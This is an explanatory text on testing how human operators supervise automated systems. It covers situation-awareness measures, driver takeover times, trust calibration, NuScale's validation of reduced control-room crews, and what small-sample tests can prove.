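Endsley introduced the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) in 1988. The operator works in a simulator until the tester stops it at an unpredictable moment, blanks the screens and asks factual questions. An operator in charge of six delivery robots might have to say which are moving, why the fourth has stopped, and which will need help within the next minute. These questions test Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, which are perception, comprehension and projection. The tester scores each level separately by comparing the answers with the simulator's records or with the answers of experts who can see everything. An operator who saw that the fourth robot had stopped but didn't know why may need a clearer status message, while one who didn't notice the stop needs a better alert.

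Preparing the questions takes a lot of work because testers must first work out what the operator needs to know, and questions for one job are of little use in another. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* adds that every answer must be clearly right or wrong.

Critics object that freezing changes what it measures. An operator who has had to state battery levels once may start watching batteries. Blanking the screens also seems to turn the test into one of memory. A person who supervises many vehicles may sensibly look up details when needed instead of memorizing them, but would score badly. The method is also hard to use outside a simulator, because real traffic can't be frozen.

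### Asking while the task runs

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Durso and colleagues developed, leaves the simulation running and the screens on. The tester signals that a question is waiting, the operator accepts it when ready, and the tester records whether the answer is right and how long it took. A quick correct answer means the operator either knew the fact or knew where to find it. But operators can put a question off until they are less busy, so the tester learns least about the busiest moments. Each question also adds to the operator's workload.

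*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compared SAGAT and SPAM mainly on sensitivity, the share of studies in which a method detected a difference that theory predicted, for example between two displays. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. SAGAT detected the difference in 85.5 per cent of 152 studies, and SPAM in 64 per cent of its studies. SAGAT's sensitivity was 94 per cent in the 64 studies that used it as intended, with real freezes, enough participants and separate scores for levels or questions. SPAM hurt performance or raised workload in six of the 15 studies that used it, while none of 11 studies found such harm from SAGAT. Endsley also found no relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory, which weakens the objection about memory.

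These figures favour freezing, but Endsley invented the freezing method. The comparison also assumes that the predicted differences were real, and studies that find no difference are harder to publish, which makes both methods look better than they are. Moens and colleagues, who reviewed 14 earlier reviews covering 38 measurement tools, recommend SAGAT as current best practice, but much of the evidence they cite for it comes from Endsley's own analyses, and they found little evidence on its reliability. They also note that reviewers who disagree about freezing often mean different things by "intrusion". The 11 studies looked for effects on performance and workload, so they don't show whether the questions teach operators what to watch.

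Some researchers hope to track an operator's awareness without interrupting them with questions. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (2025), Festa, Kim and colleagues, including Endsley, studied brain recordings as a way to do this. Eye tracking is more common, but it mainly measures perception, not understanding.

### Rating one's own awareness

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) needs no freezes and no tailored questions. After the task, operators rate ten items in three groups. Demand covers how unstable, complex and changeable the situation was. Supply covers how alert and focused the operators were, how they divided their attention, and how much capacity they had to spare. Understanding covers how much information they had, how good it was, and how familiar the situation felt. The tester adds up each group and calculates:

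**awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)**

For example, *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 18 people monitored a simulated driverless car and a simulated drone. When the car was shown on ordinary screens, participants gave the three understanding items an average of 4.99 out of 10, the three demand items 3.90 and the four supply items 4.50. The totals are therefore 15.0 for understanding, 11.7 for demand and 18.0 for supply, which gives an awareness score of 15.0 − (11.7 − 18.0), or 21.3.

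Such self-ratings are weak because people cannot account for what they missed. A remote operator who never saw a cyclist has no reason to give a lower score. Endsley argues that self-ratings reflect confidence and workload more than awareness, and Moens and colleagues report that most studies found no significant correlation between SART scores and answers to factual questions. The outcome can also affect the ratings, since an operator who finishes a shift without a collision may conclude that they knew what was going on.

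In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, each participant used camera views on screens, a vest that vibrated to show where a hazard was (with the screens off), and both together. Each trial began with about ten quiet seconds. Then a tone sounded and up to three other vehicles converged on the car or drone from about 50 metres away. Participants took as long as they liked before pressing a key and saying how many hazards there had been, where, and in what order. They then filled in the SART and NASA-TLX questionnaires. Each person completed three trials in each of the six conditions.

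| Vehicle | Information | Awareness (SART) | Understanding (average item) | Workload (NASA-TLX) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Screens | 21.28 | 4.99 | 4.74 |
| Car | Vest | 23.69 | 5.27 | 4.64 |
| Car | Both | 25.45 | 5.88 | 4.81 |
| Drone | Screens | 15.98 | 4.30 | 5.44 |
| Drone | Vest | 21.52 | 4.95 | 5.53 |
| Drone | Both | 21.52 | 5.09 | 5.79 |

Participants rated their awareness higher with the screens off than when they could see. Wang and colleagues conclude that vibration alone is enough for hazard awareness and adds no workload. That may be true, since the vest pointed to each hazard and left out everything else. But a person who feels two vibrations and believes there are two hazards will be just as confident if the vest has missed a third. Comparing the spoken reports with the actual hazards in the simulator could have shown whether participants' awareness was accurate, but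 the paper gives no accuracy figures for those reports.

The drone's lower scores are hard to interpret too. With screens alone, awareness was 5.3 points lower for the drone than for the car. Higher demand ratings lowered the score by 5.6 points and lower understanding ratings lowered it by 2.1, while higher supply ratings raised it by 2.4. Most of the drop came from participants rating the situation as more demanding, which is close to what a workload questionnaire measures. Demand and NASA-TLX scores were positively correlated in all six conditions (0.55 to 0.90). Wang and colleagues cite a study of licensed control-room operators in which only the understanding ratings were distinct from workload. Compared with screens alone, understanding ratings were clearly higher when participants had both screens and vest, but not when they had only the vest.

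Hazards could also come from 14 positions at three heights around the drone, compared with eight around the car, and the drone's vest signals were more complicated. The experiment therefore does not show that drones are inherently harder to monitor. It also does not show whether people would notice a hazard unprompted, because a tone announced every hazard.

### Catching failures

In a test of failure detection, testers plant faults among normal events and count four outcomes. The operator can report a fault (a hit), overlook it (a miss), report a fault that isn't there (a false alarm), or leave a normal event alone. They must decide beforehand how late a report may come and still count as a hit.

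A tester has to count false alarms as well as hits, since an operator who reports everything never misses a fault. In a hypothetical test of 200 events, 20 of them faults, Anna catches 18 faults and raises 60 false alarms, while Ben catches 14 and raises four. Signal detection theory separates how well people tell faults from normal events from how readily they report a fault. To measure the first, the tester converts the hit rate and the false-alarm rate into standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve, then subtracts the false-alarm score from the hit score. Anna's rates of 90 and 33 per cent give 1.28 − (−0.43), or 1.71. Ben's rates of 70 and 2.2 per cent give 0.52 − (−2.01), or 2.53.

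Ben is better at telling faults from normal events but speaks up only when fairly sure. Telling him to report doubtful cases might be enough to improve his hit rate, while Anna probably needs clearer displays or more training. Anna may still be safer to have on shift if a miss could kill someone and a false alarm wastes half a minute. A fault rate of one event in ten is also far higher than most supervisors of reliable machines ever see, and people who rarely meet a fault tend to report a smaller share of those that occur.

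### How long does a takeover take?

Most research on takeovers concerns cars. The usual measure is the time from the car's takeover request, or from the event that calls for action, to the driver's first real intervention. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, note that some researchers measure until the driver's hands reach the wheel, while others measure until a deliberate input, typically turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal past 10 per cent of its travel. Timing the hands gives shorter times and mostly measures reflexes.

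Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, nearly all of them done in driving simulators. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, and the individual averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Comparisons within studies, comparisons across studies, and a statistical model combining both gave similar results. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They took longer when they were holding a phone or tablet or had their eyes on another task. Age had no consistent effect.

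Drivers take longer to take over when they get more warning, by 0.2 to 0.3 seconds for each extra second, according to *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021). In the slowest case that Zhang and colleagues describe, drivers had a 60-second countdown and took almost 20 seconds on average. They were probably in no hurry, so their average time is weak evidence of how fast they could have been. Takeover time depends on what drivers choose to do as well as what they are able to do, and a test that gives a generous warning cannot separate the two.

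Drivers also took over faster if they had already done so in the same experiment. A tester who averages ten takeovers per person is therefore mostly measuring practised drivers. The first, unexpected takeover is closest to what happens on the road, and each participant can provide only one.

Averages also mislead because takeover times have a long tail of slow responses. Zhang and colleagues found that these raised the mean to about 12 per cent above the median in 14 studies that reported both. Suppose 90 drivers take over in two seconds and ten need nine seconds. The average is 2.7 seconds, which is almost exactly the pooled figure and well within the seven-second warning that many experimenters use, but one driver in ten would not have responded when the seven seconds ran out.

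Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, also note that the 129 studies report averages, that individuals may have taken much longer, and that collisions come from the outliers. Conditions that raised the average takeover time also widened the spread, so the slowest drivers fall furthest behind when the task is already hard. For a safety decision, testers should report the time within which 95 or 99 per cent of drivers responded and the number who never responded. A driver who slept through the request has no takeover time, and leaving that person out makes the average look better.

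### Why a fast takeover can be a bad one

A driver who looks up from a film and sees brake lights may take over within one second but swerve into an occupied lane. Takeover quality is how well the driver handles the car after taking over. Testers look at how hard the driver brakes and steers, whether the car stays in its lane, and how close it comes to a crash. They often measure that closeness as time to collision, the seconds left before impact if both vehicles keep their present speed and course.

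The *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that shorter takeover times were associated with harsher acceleration, more weaving in the lane and moderately more crashes. A fast takeover alone therefore does not show that the driver succeeded. Haste may explain the worse outcomes, but an emergency can also make drivers react faster and make a crash more likely, so the correlation does not prove that the same drivers would have done better by waiting.

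Much of the work of taking control comes after the driver's first input. Liang and colleagues compared the warning times recommended in ten studies with drivers' response times. Drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to respond, and the recommended warnings gave them another six seconds. Drivers use that time to check mirrors, choose a manoeuvre and steady the car. A much earlier warning can backfire, because drivers who see no reason for it may take it for a false alarm.

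Researchers have not agreed on how to measure the quality of a takeover. Liang and colleagues counted 38 indicators, and some conflict. One team treats a longer minimum time to collision as a sign of a good takeover, while another objects that drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly. Researchers should therefore set their criteria before the first drive, so that they can't later pick the indicator that suits them.

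Recordings from real roads show that timing a driver only up to the moment of takeover can miss the most dangerous part, which may come just afterwards. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers whose cars steered and kept their distance while the driver watched the road. They examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the margin was smallest about 1.2 seconds after the switch, on average. The drivers did not necessarily cause this, since the gap was already shrinking and brakes take time to work.

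Many of these drivers had received no request to take over. In 65.6 per cent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act while the assistance was still on. Without a request, there is no response time to measure, so the useful question is how early the driver saw the need to act.

### Trust and reliance

Whether an operator steps in depends partly on trust, an attitude that a questionnaire can record. Trust differs from reliance, which is the behaviour of accepting the machine's proposals, leaving it in control or not checking its work. *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021), a framework for American military testers, lists trust under judgements and attitudes and reliance under performance. An operator can have one without the other. A tired operator may distrust a system and still accept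 whatever it proposes because checking takes effort, and a cautious one may trust it fully and check anyway because the rules require it.

An operator's actions alone do not show whether their trust in a system is justified. If the system is right 99 times in 100, an operator who accepts every proposal looks almost the same as one who judges each carefully. To tell them apart, the tester has to make the system perform worse. Bond, Glenister and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Exercises and Automation Transparency*, call over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse".

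Say a driverless vehicle sends its operator 100 proposals in clear weather, 90 of them right, and 100 in fog, 60 of them right. Three invented operators accept these numbers:

| Operator | Clear: right proposals accepted (of 90) | Clear: wrong accepted (of 10) | Fog: right accepted (of 60) | Fog: wrong accepted (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind trust | 90 | 10 | 60 | 40 |
| General distrust | 45 | 5 | 30 | 20 |
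| Calibrated trust | 86 | 3 | 54 | 9 |

The first and third operators differ by only seven wrong proposals in clear weather but by 31 in fog. The second operator rejects half of all proposals, good or bad, and might seem careful if the tester counted only rejections.

An operator with calibrated trust should check the system's proposals more in the fog, not simply accept 60 per cent of them because the system is right 60 per cent of the time. An operator who accepted 60 per cent at random would make the correct call in only 52 cases out of 100, compared with 60 if they accepted every proposal. To measure checking, testers also record how often people open the raw video, ask for more information or slow the vehicle down. If they also ask for trust ratings before and after the fog, they can see whether trust and behaviour changed together.

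### The same words for different measurements

Combining results from such tests is difficult because researchers define the basic terms differently. Teo, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Agent Teaming*, examined 74 experiments on people working with robots and other automated systems, all from American military laboratories. They sorted the outcomes into 86 categories and the factors that researchers varied into 89. Workload appeared in 46 studies, with 13 measures, and researchers scored the NASA-TLX alone in three ways. Only nine studies measured trust, and they used several questionnaires and more than one definition. Some abbreviations also have two meanings. SART can refer to a rating of one's own awareness or, in vigilance research, to an unrelated attention test.

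The choice of measure can change the finding. Teo and colleagues describe two studies of whether the level of automation affected workload, both using the same task, in which operators examined images and released weapons. One study found an effect using its own rating scale, while the other found none using a different measure, so a reader cannot tell whether the level of automation mattered.

Reliability, which a test of trust has to vary, had no common scale either. Across the four studies that varied it, "low" meant that the system was right 55 or 60 per cent of the time, and "high" meant anything from 86.7 to 100 per cent. A summary would put that whole upper range under high reliability, even though an operator has good reason to stay alert when the system is wrong once in eight proposals, and learns that checking is pointless when it never fails. The low settings are barely better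 than a coin toss for a yes-or-no decision, and no company would put such a system on the road. Experiments of this kind can show whether people notice a large drop in reliability, but they are much weaker evidence of how an operator will respond when a system that has worked perfectly for three months makes its first serious mistake.

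## How is a human-in-the-loop simulator test designed and judged?

Measures of workload, awareness and response time can support a decision when testers include them in a human-in-the-loop test of a whole system, such as a simulated control room with real operators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) judges such tests against its detailed guide, the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model (NUREG-0711)*. The guide's third revision, from 2012, was still the newest listed in April 2025.

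NuScale used such tests to argue that a new kind of nuclear plant needs far fewer operators. It designs small reactors, or units, and planned to run up to 12 of them from one control room. US rules call for a licensed operator at the controls for each fuelled reactor, which implies up to 12 people, and the staffing table in the rules stops at two units per control room. *Operating Crew Performance with Advanced Technologies*, by two NuScale managers (Tovar and Bowman, 2020), reports that with a separate control room for every two units, the plant would need 30 operators on duty at a time under the rules, and 180 to fill six shifts.

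NuScale proposed six operators for all 12 units and tested that number in August 2016. It then ran a broader validation with three crews and 12 scenarios, and in May 2019 it tested crews of three operators. *NuScale Power, LLC Submittal of the Approved Version of NuScale Topical Report* (Shaver, 2021) contains NuScale's report on the 2019 test, the regulator's evaluation and the company's answers to the regulator's questions.

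### Stating the claim

A test needs a claim specific enough for the results to contradict. In 2019, for example, NuScale claimed that three licensed operators could safely run up to 12 units from one control room under high workload. That claim specifies the crew, the system and the conditions. The NRC wants objectives at this level of detail, such as showing that a company's smallest permitted crew can cope, that operators finish specific tasks in time, and that they notice and recover from their own errors.

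NuScale at first wrote that the workload in its test "bounds" the workload to be expected, meaning that no real shift would be harder. A handful of scenarios could not support that claim. When the regulator asked how the scenarios did this, NuScale dropped the word and wrote that they were "representative of the highest-workload conditions the operators might face".

The simulator test comes late in the design process. Designers first check the displays and controls against a list of what each task requires, which reveals a missing gauge without involving operators. They also try out parts of the interface, such as the coding of alarms, while the design is still easy to change. The NRC keeps these exploratory trials separate from validation of the finished design. NASA follows a similar order for crewed spacecraft, repeating human-in-the-loop evaluations as the design matures, from rough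 mock-ups to realistic simulators.

### Choosing and training the crews

The NRC wants participants who resemble a reactor's real workforce, meaning licensed operators rather than instructors or engineers, with a realistic spread of age, skill and experience. It tells companies to avoid members of the design organisation, people who took part in earlier evaluations, and crews picked for their good performance. Any of these could make the system look easier to operate than it is.

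Training has to make participants competent without rehearsing the test. NuScale's 2019 crews had received 260 hours of classroom teaching and 120 hours of simulator training for the earlier validation, and then received four hours of refresher classes and 30 hours of simulator practice. The regulator compared the practice sessions with the test and found that 3 of the 20 test events had appeared in training. Some overlap is realistic, because working operators also train for likely faults, but if most of the events had overlapped, the test would mainly have measured memory.

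### Building the scenarios

Testers can't cover every situation, so they have to sample. The NRC asks companies to vary the state of the plant, the kind of task and the circumstances that lead people to make mistakes, such as fatigue, noise, poor lighting and a sudden burst of signals after a quiet spell. Some scenarios should go beyond what the written procedures cover. The NRC's example is a broken tube in a steam generator when the radiation monitors that would normally reveal it have also failed. The remaining signs are slight changes in pressure and water level that could have other causes, so operators have to reason from their knowledge of the plant.

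The NRC warns against relying too heavily on scenarios that the company expects to go well, that are easy to set up, or that follow a textbook accident. NuScale used a computer to draw the first set of events at random from its list of high-workload tasks, then developed them into three scenarios that together were meant to cover 70 per cent of the conditions in the NRC's guide. The random draw made it harder to favour faults that the interface handles well, although the company had written the list.

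A test of supervisory control needs automation failures, because if all the automation works, the machine does most of the job and the test reveals little about the operator. The NRC therefore wants scenarios in which sensors, automatic controls, alarms, displays or computer-based procedures fail. For its 2016 test, NuScale considered a loss of all the digital systems that run the plant in normal operation. These systems have several layers of backup, so its engineers did not think this could really happen, but they found it a useful theme because it covers many smaller failures that could.

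Control room operators also spend much of their time talking to people outside the control room. Test staff play these people, and the NRC asks for scripts that set out what each of them knows and how they answer likely questions. Without a script, a staff member might solve the problem for one crew and not for another. The script should also allow for realistic delays. If a worker has to enter a contaminated area, the crew should wait as long as the worker would need to put on protective clothing.

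Participants must not know in advance what will happen in the test. NuScale wrote new scenarios for 2019 because the 2016 ones had circulated inside the company. NRC's *Human Factors Engineering*, the regulator's review of a newer NuScale design with six units, describes further precautions the company plans to take. At least two crews will run each scenario, and the order of scenarios will vary between crews. The quiet period before the first fault will also vary, so that crews can't learn when to expect it. A separate crew will try out the whole test beforehand and take no part in the real one.

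### Pass marks, observers and repairs

The NRC separates pass/fail measures, used to decide whether the design is acceptable, from diagnostic measures, which help explain why a crew did well or badly. The company has to specify both kinds of measure and their criteria for each scenario before the test.

One of NuScale's pass criteria covered a rare accident in which operators have to add water to a failing unit. The plant's risk analysis assumed they had 56 minutes to do this. NuScale allowed its crews no more than three quarters of that, or 42 minutes, and the two crews in 2016 took 12 and 14 minutes. When a workload score was high, the testers questioned the operators and looked more closely at what had happened, but they did not fail the crew for it.

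Observers can also bias a test. The NRC wants a validation team whose members have never worked on the design, though they may work for the same company. NuScale objected that complete outsiders judge a new control room by the habits of older plants and miss signs that it is not working as intended. For its six-unit design, it proposed a mixed team in which at least half the members were independent of the group that designed the control room, and the NRC accepted. This compromise is reasonable for pass marks based on recorded times, which don't depend on who is observing. It is riskier for judgements about why an operator hesitated, because a designer may be inclined to blame the operator rather than the screen.

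When a crew falls short, the testers have to find the cause, change the design and check the change. NuScale sorts problems into three levels. Before validation ends, it has to fix those that could affect safety, and before the design is complete, those that affect how well the plant runs. It may leave minor ones unfixed if it records why. For each problem, the team also considers whether the same fault exists elsewhere in the control room and whether the repair creates a new one. A failed scenario can count as passed once the company has remedied the failure. By 2019, NuScale had already gone through one such round on its simulator, revising screens and procedures after the broader validation.

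### Six operators, then three

In the 2016 test, two crews ran three scenarios each. Each crew had three reactor operators and three senior operators, among them a shift manager, a supervisor and a technical adviser. Staff from the regulator watched one of the two weeks of testing. NRC's *Human Factors Engineering*, their 2020 review of the 12-unit design, reports that the operators completed every task. For example, they noticed an unexpected rise in one unit's power within seconds of it appearing on the screens. Regulators also attended two of the seven weeks of the broader validation and concluded that six operators were enough.

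In 2019 there were again two crews with three scenarios each, but each crew had only a supervisor, who doubled as shift manager, and two reactor operators. The evidence for three operators therefore comes mainly from six people and six runs. NuScale kept the exact events confidential, but the record that Shaver submitted gives an outline:

1. A unit leaked coolant and the crew had to inject water. The testers had arranged for this to fail, so the core suffered damage whatever the crew did.
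2. One unit had a severe accident of a kind that can occur at low power or during shutdown, while other faults occurred on a second unit.
3. A single event affected every unit, and the crew had to shut them down by hand. There was no time pressure, but there were a great many steps.

NuScale then built automation failures into these scenarios. Both crews completed every task on time, except that one crew never finished an administrative task in the third scenario. Both crews had interrupted that task to deal with a fault on one of the units. The task had no time limit, and the regulator thought the crews were right to put it aside.

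The workload scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, were low:

| Role | Average workload | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor operator 1 | 21 | 15 | 28 |
| Reactor operator 2 | 13 | 10 | 15 |
| Supervisor | 18 | 11 | 25 |

These are raw NASA-TLX scores, because NuScale had stopped using the weights after 2016. Raw scores run low for desk work because physical demand counts as much as each of the other five scales, but the effect here is small. If the operator with an average of 28 rated physical demand at zero, the other five scales would average about 34. The highest single rating was 80, which a supervisor gave for frustration in the scenario that nobody could win. Both supervisors called that scenario very stressful.

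Operators answered 90 to 100 per cent of the questions about the state of the plant correctly, with an average of 97. The regulator took this as a sign that they kept track of events even at the busiest moments. But scores this close to the maximum may mean that the questions were easy, and they can't show whether three people understood the plant less well than six would have.

A dress rehearsal before the 2019 test allows a closer comparison, because the crews of three ran the 2016 scenarios. They took 10 and 15 minutes to add water, compared with 12 and 14 minutes for the crews of six. Average awareness was 93 per cent in both years, and workload was similar except for one person in 2016 who gave high ratings throughout. Halving the crew made no visible difference, but the later crews were different people using an improved interface, and either change could have hidden any harm to performance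 from having fewer people. NuScale also could not rule out that someone had read the old scenarios, which were on a company drive, although the crews' behaviour suggested that they had not.

### Why the regulator accepted three

The regulator's main criterion was whether the crews completed their tasks. It also considered workload, because an overloaded crew has little capacity left if something else goes wrong, and awareness, because a crew that misreads the plant may do the wrong thing. Neither had a fixed limit. NuScale acknowledged that workload rose at certain points but argued that "a preponderance of evidence" from ratings, observation and interviews showed it was acceptable. That is a sensible way to judge workload without an established limit, but it means several reassuring measures can outweigh a worrying one. The decision therefore depended heavily on how well the crews had performed.

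It depended even more on the reactor, whose safety systems work without operator action in the accidents the plant is designed to withstand. In much rarer accidents, in which several safety systems fail, only two operator actions are important, according to the risk analysis. One person can carry out either of them from the control room with plenty of time to spare. NuScale argued that extra operators would not make success more likely.

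The approval therefore came with conditions. A plant can use the three-operator plan only if its design still needs no operator action in expected accidents and no more than a couple of simple actions in rare ones. It also has to keep the displays that show the state of the safety functions at a glance and link alarms to the right procedures. The test crews had no firefighting duties, did not direct refuelling and had someone else to handle calls to outside agencies in an emergency. If a plant owner changes any of these arrangements, it has to assess the effect on workload before using the plan. Each owner still has to request its own exemption from the ordinary staffing rules.

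These conditions make the approval much more credible than six runs alone would, but they also limit what other industries can learn from it. A remote operator with ten seconds to prevent a collision is in a very different position from a reactor crew with most of an hour.

The smaller crew also had no shift technical adviser, an engineer US plants have had to keep on duty since the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. NuScale found that 17 of the adviser's 27 remaining tasks were oversight that the supervisor already shared, eight belonged to the emergency plan, and two were administrative. The regulator agreed that the second senior operator could give the supervisor independent advice, and saw in the recordings that this person had time to do so. But this operator is also one of the two reactor operators, and is likely to be busiest when the supervisor most needs a second opinion. The regulator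 relied on accidents at this plant developing slowly, which leaves time to call an off-shift engineer.

### Familiar participants and a full room

All six participants in 2019 had taken part in the broader validation, although the NRC advises against reusing people from earlier evaluations. NuScale replied that training new crews would have added up to five months. It first chose the three available participants who worked for the company, then two who lived nearby, and chose the sixth partly to add variety in age and skills. It said it had ignored their earlier performance and that none of them had seen the scenarios or helped design the control room or the test.

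The regulator accepted this, citing the range of ages, backgrounds and performance and the small overlap between training and test. In its evaluation, it discussed the advice against choosing good performers but not the advice against reusing participants. These six knew how NuScale runs a test, and they were using screens that the company had revised partly in response to comments from their own group in the earlier validation. New operators might find those screens harder to use. The participants' experience with the plant is not a problem in itself, since real operators will have plenty.

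The regulator also noticed that all three operators were in the control room at the start of every scenario, although the staffing plan requires only two there and allows the third to be anywhere on the site. NuScale answered that starting with one operator away would mainly have tested whether the others could call them back, which other parts of the validation had covered. It added that two people could begin to stabilise the plant at once, and that paperwork for the emergency plan could wait. The regulator agreed, because each of the two important actions needs only one operator.

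This answer addresses the reactor's safety, but it leaves part of the original claim untested. NuScale measured the workload and awareness of three people who had watched the fault develop together. An operator who walks in ten minutes later has to catch up, like the operator Bainbridge describes being called in by an alarm, and someone has to stop work to explain. In some of the recorded runs, the regulator saw a supervisor heavily occupied with telephone calls while both reactor operators were busy with the plant. With one of the three away, those calls would take attention from controlling the units. NuScale could have tested this with little extra effort by starting one scenario with an operator outside the room.

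### From 12 units to six

NuScale later applied for approval of the US460, which has up to six units in one control room. The ordinary rules would require six operators at the controls, but NuScale again proposed three, relying on the tests it had already run. The NRC accepted those tests as a basis for an exemption, reasoning that a crew able to handle 12 units in difficult conditions would have less work with six. Design changes had also reduced the risk attached to the two important actions, so the US460 had no important actions.

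Running fewer units makes overload less likely but also leaves the crew with less to do. All three scenarios in 2019 were designed to be busy, so they did not test how a crew responds after hours without an event. The NRC recognised that operators with too little to do may turn to other tasks and notice a change late. It still judged the plant safe because one crew member's main job is to watch it, alarms signal changes, and no accident requires a quick response. The last reason is the strongest, given Bainbridge's doubts about relying on watching and alarms.

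The three-operator crew has not yet been tested in a full validation of the six-unit plant's control room. The NRC allowed this test to wait until a customer builds a plant, but the owner has to complete it before loading fuel. Under NuScale's plan, design engineers can serve in the test crews if they did not work on the control room or the validation. The NRC saw no risk of bias in that, although its own guidance is that companies should avoid using members of the design organisation. If three operators prove too few, the owner will have to change the staffing before the plant can run.

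## How much can a test with few participants prove?

Simulator time and qualified crews are expensive, so many tests of whole systems have fewer than twenty participants. Two short formulas show how much such a test can reveal.

### Finding a problem and bounding its frequency

Suppose a share p of all operators would misread a certain alarm. One operator picked at random reads it correctly with probability 1 − p, and n operators all read it correctly with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one person in the test misreads it is therefore:

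**1 − (1 − p)^n**

If one operator in ten would misread the alarm, a test with 15 participants has a 79 per cent chance of revealing the problem.

Now suppose that nobody misreads it. The tester wants to know how common the problem could still be. By convention, the upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5 per cent chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives this 95 per cent limit:

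**1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

After nine runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 28 per cent. A system that fails 28 per cent of the time would still complete nine runs without a failure about one time in twenty.

| Independent runs | Chance of seeing a problem that affects 10% | Chance of seeing a problem that affects 1% | Upper limit on the failure rate if no run fails |
|---|---|---|---|
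| 5 | 41% | 5% | 45% |
| 9 | 61% | 9% | 28% |
| 15 | 79% | 14% | 18% |
| 30 | 96% | 26% | 10% |
| 299 | almost 100% | 95% | just under 1% |

For larger tests, the limit is about 3 divided by n. Showing that a failure happens on fewer than one flight in a million would take about three million flights without that failure, which is too many to run in any simulator.

### Fifteen people per user group

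The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies on small tests when it reviews medical devices. Its 2016 guidance suggests including at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users in the final validation test. If both nurses and patients use an infusion pump, the manufacturer would recruit at least 15 of each, because a label that is clear to a nurse may confuse a patient.

In an experiment published in 2003, Laura Faulkner had 60 people use the same software to see how many of its problems smaller groups would find. Random sets of five users found 85 per cent of the known problems on average, but the worst set found only 55 per cent. With 15 users, the average was 97 per cent and the worst set found 90 per cent.

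The FDA does not treat a test without errors as a measure of the error rate. Participants carry out the tasks in which a mistake could cause serious harm. The manufacturer must investigate every error and close call, ask the participant what led to it, and consider whether a design change would reduce the risk. Testing 15 people this way is sensible, but manufacturers must rely on analysis to find rare errors. A mistake that one patient in a hundred would make has a 14 per cent chance of appearing in a test of 15 patients, but if 100,000 patients use the pump, a thousand of them will make it.

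### Repeated runs and used-up surprises

Both formulas assume that the runs are independent, but runs by the same crew are not, because the crew brings the same training and habits to each one. If three crews fly five scenarios each and nothing goes wrong, the formula counts 15 runs and gives a limit of 18 per cent. But if a dangerous habit is something a crew either has or lacks, the sample size is three, and the limit is 63 per cent.

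The effective number of independent runs usually lies between the number of crews and the total number of runs. A common approximation divides the total by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs per crew and r is the correlation between runs by the same crew. With a correlation of 0.5, the 15 runs count as five independent runs, and the limit is 45 per cent. NuScale's six runs with three operators, for example, came from only two crews.

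Extra runs are even less useful when the test depends on surprise, because each pilot, like a driver in a takeover study, can be surprised only once. Buch (2023), in *Detailed Research and Test Activity Plan*, proposed bringing pilots back for a second flight after eight to twelve weeks, partly so that they would forget the details of the first. Pilots might forget which fault had occurred, but they would be unlikely to forget that there had been one.

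### Nine crews and a resting captain

European rules require two pilots at the controls of every passenger jet. Aircraft manufacturers have asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to consider letting one pilot fly the cruise alone while the other rests. EASA would allow this only if it is at least as safe as flying with two.

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes research commissioned by EASA in which nine crews flew two scenarios in a certified Airbus A350 simulator in September 2024. In each scenario, the captain left the cockpit and waited in a briefing room or coffee bar while the other pilot flew. When the flying pilot pressed a call button, a researcher brought the captain back within a few minutes. For 15 minutes after the call, the captain was supposed to observe and be briefed, but not act or take part in decisions.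 This rule simulated sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. The captains had not actually been asleep, and all the pilots knew that events would cut the solo period short.

In the medical scenario, the cabin crew reported a dizzy passenger on a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires. He lost consciousness, seemed to recover, and then became so ill that a doctor on board wanted to land as quickly as possible. Meanwhile, bad weather closed Lisbon, the most obvious place to land. Four of the flying pilots called the captain back after the first or second report, and five waited for the last report.

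The flying pilots found most of this manageable. Their median rating for mental demand before the captain was back on duty was 3 on a scale from 0 to 10. But the ratings ranged from 1 to 8.5, and the highest came from a pilot whose crew chose a very close airport and had to descend steeply.

In five of the nine crews, the captain began helping the flying pilot before the 15 minutes were over, typically by entering data into the aircraft's computers and joining in the decision about where to land. One captain took up his normal duties about a minute and a half after sitting down. The ratings for flying alone therefore partly reflect flying with help.

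Here a small sample can support a fairly strong conclusion. Five of the nine crews broke the rule, which gives a 95 per cent range of 21 to 86 per cent for the share of crews that would break it. Even 21 per cent is far too high for a safeguard. The weakness is the staging, because these captains were wide awake and had little reason to sit still, and the researchers had decided not to stop them. But several pilots called the fixed waiting time artificial, which suggests that the rule would work badly on a real flight too.

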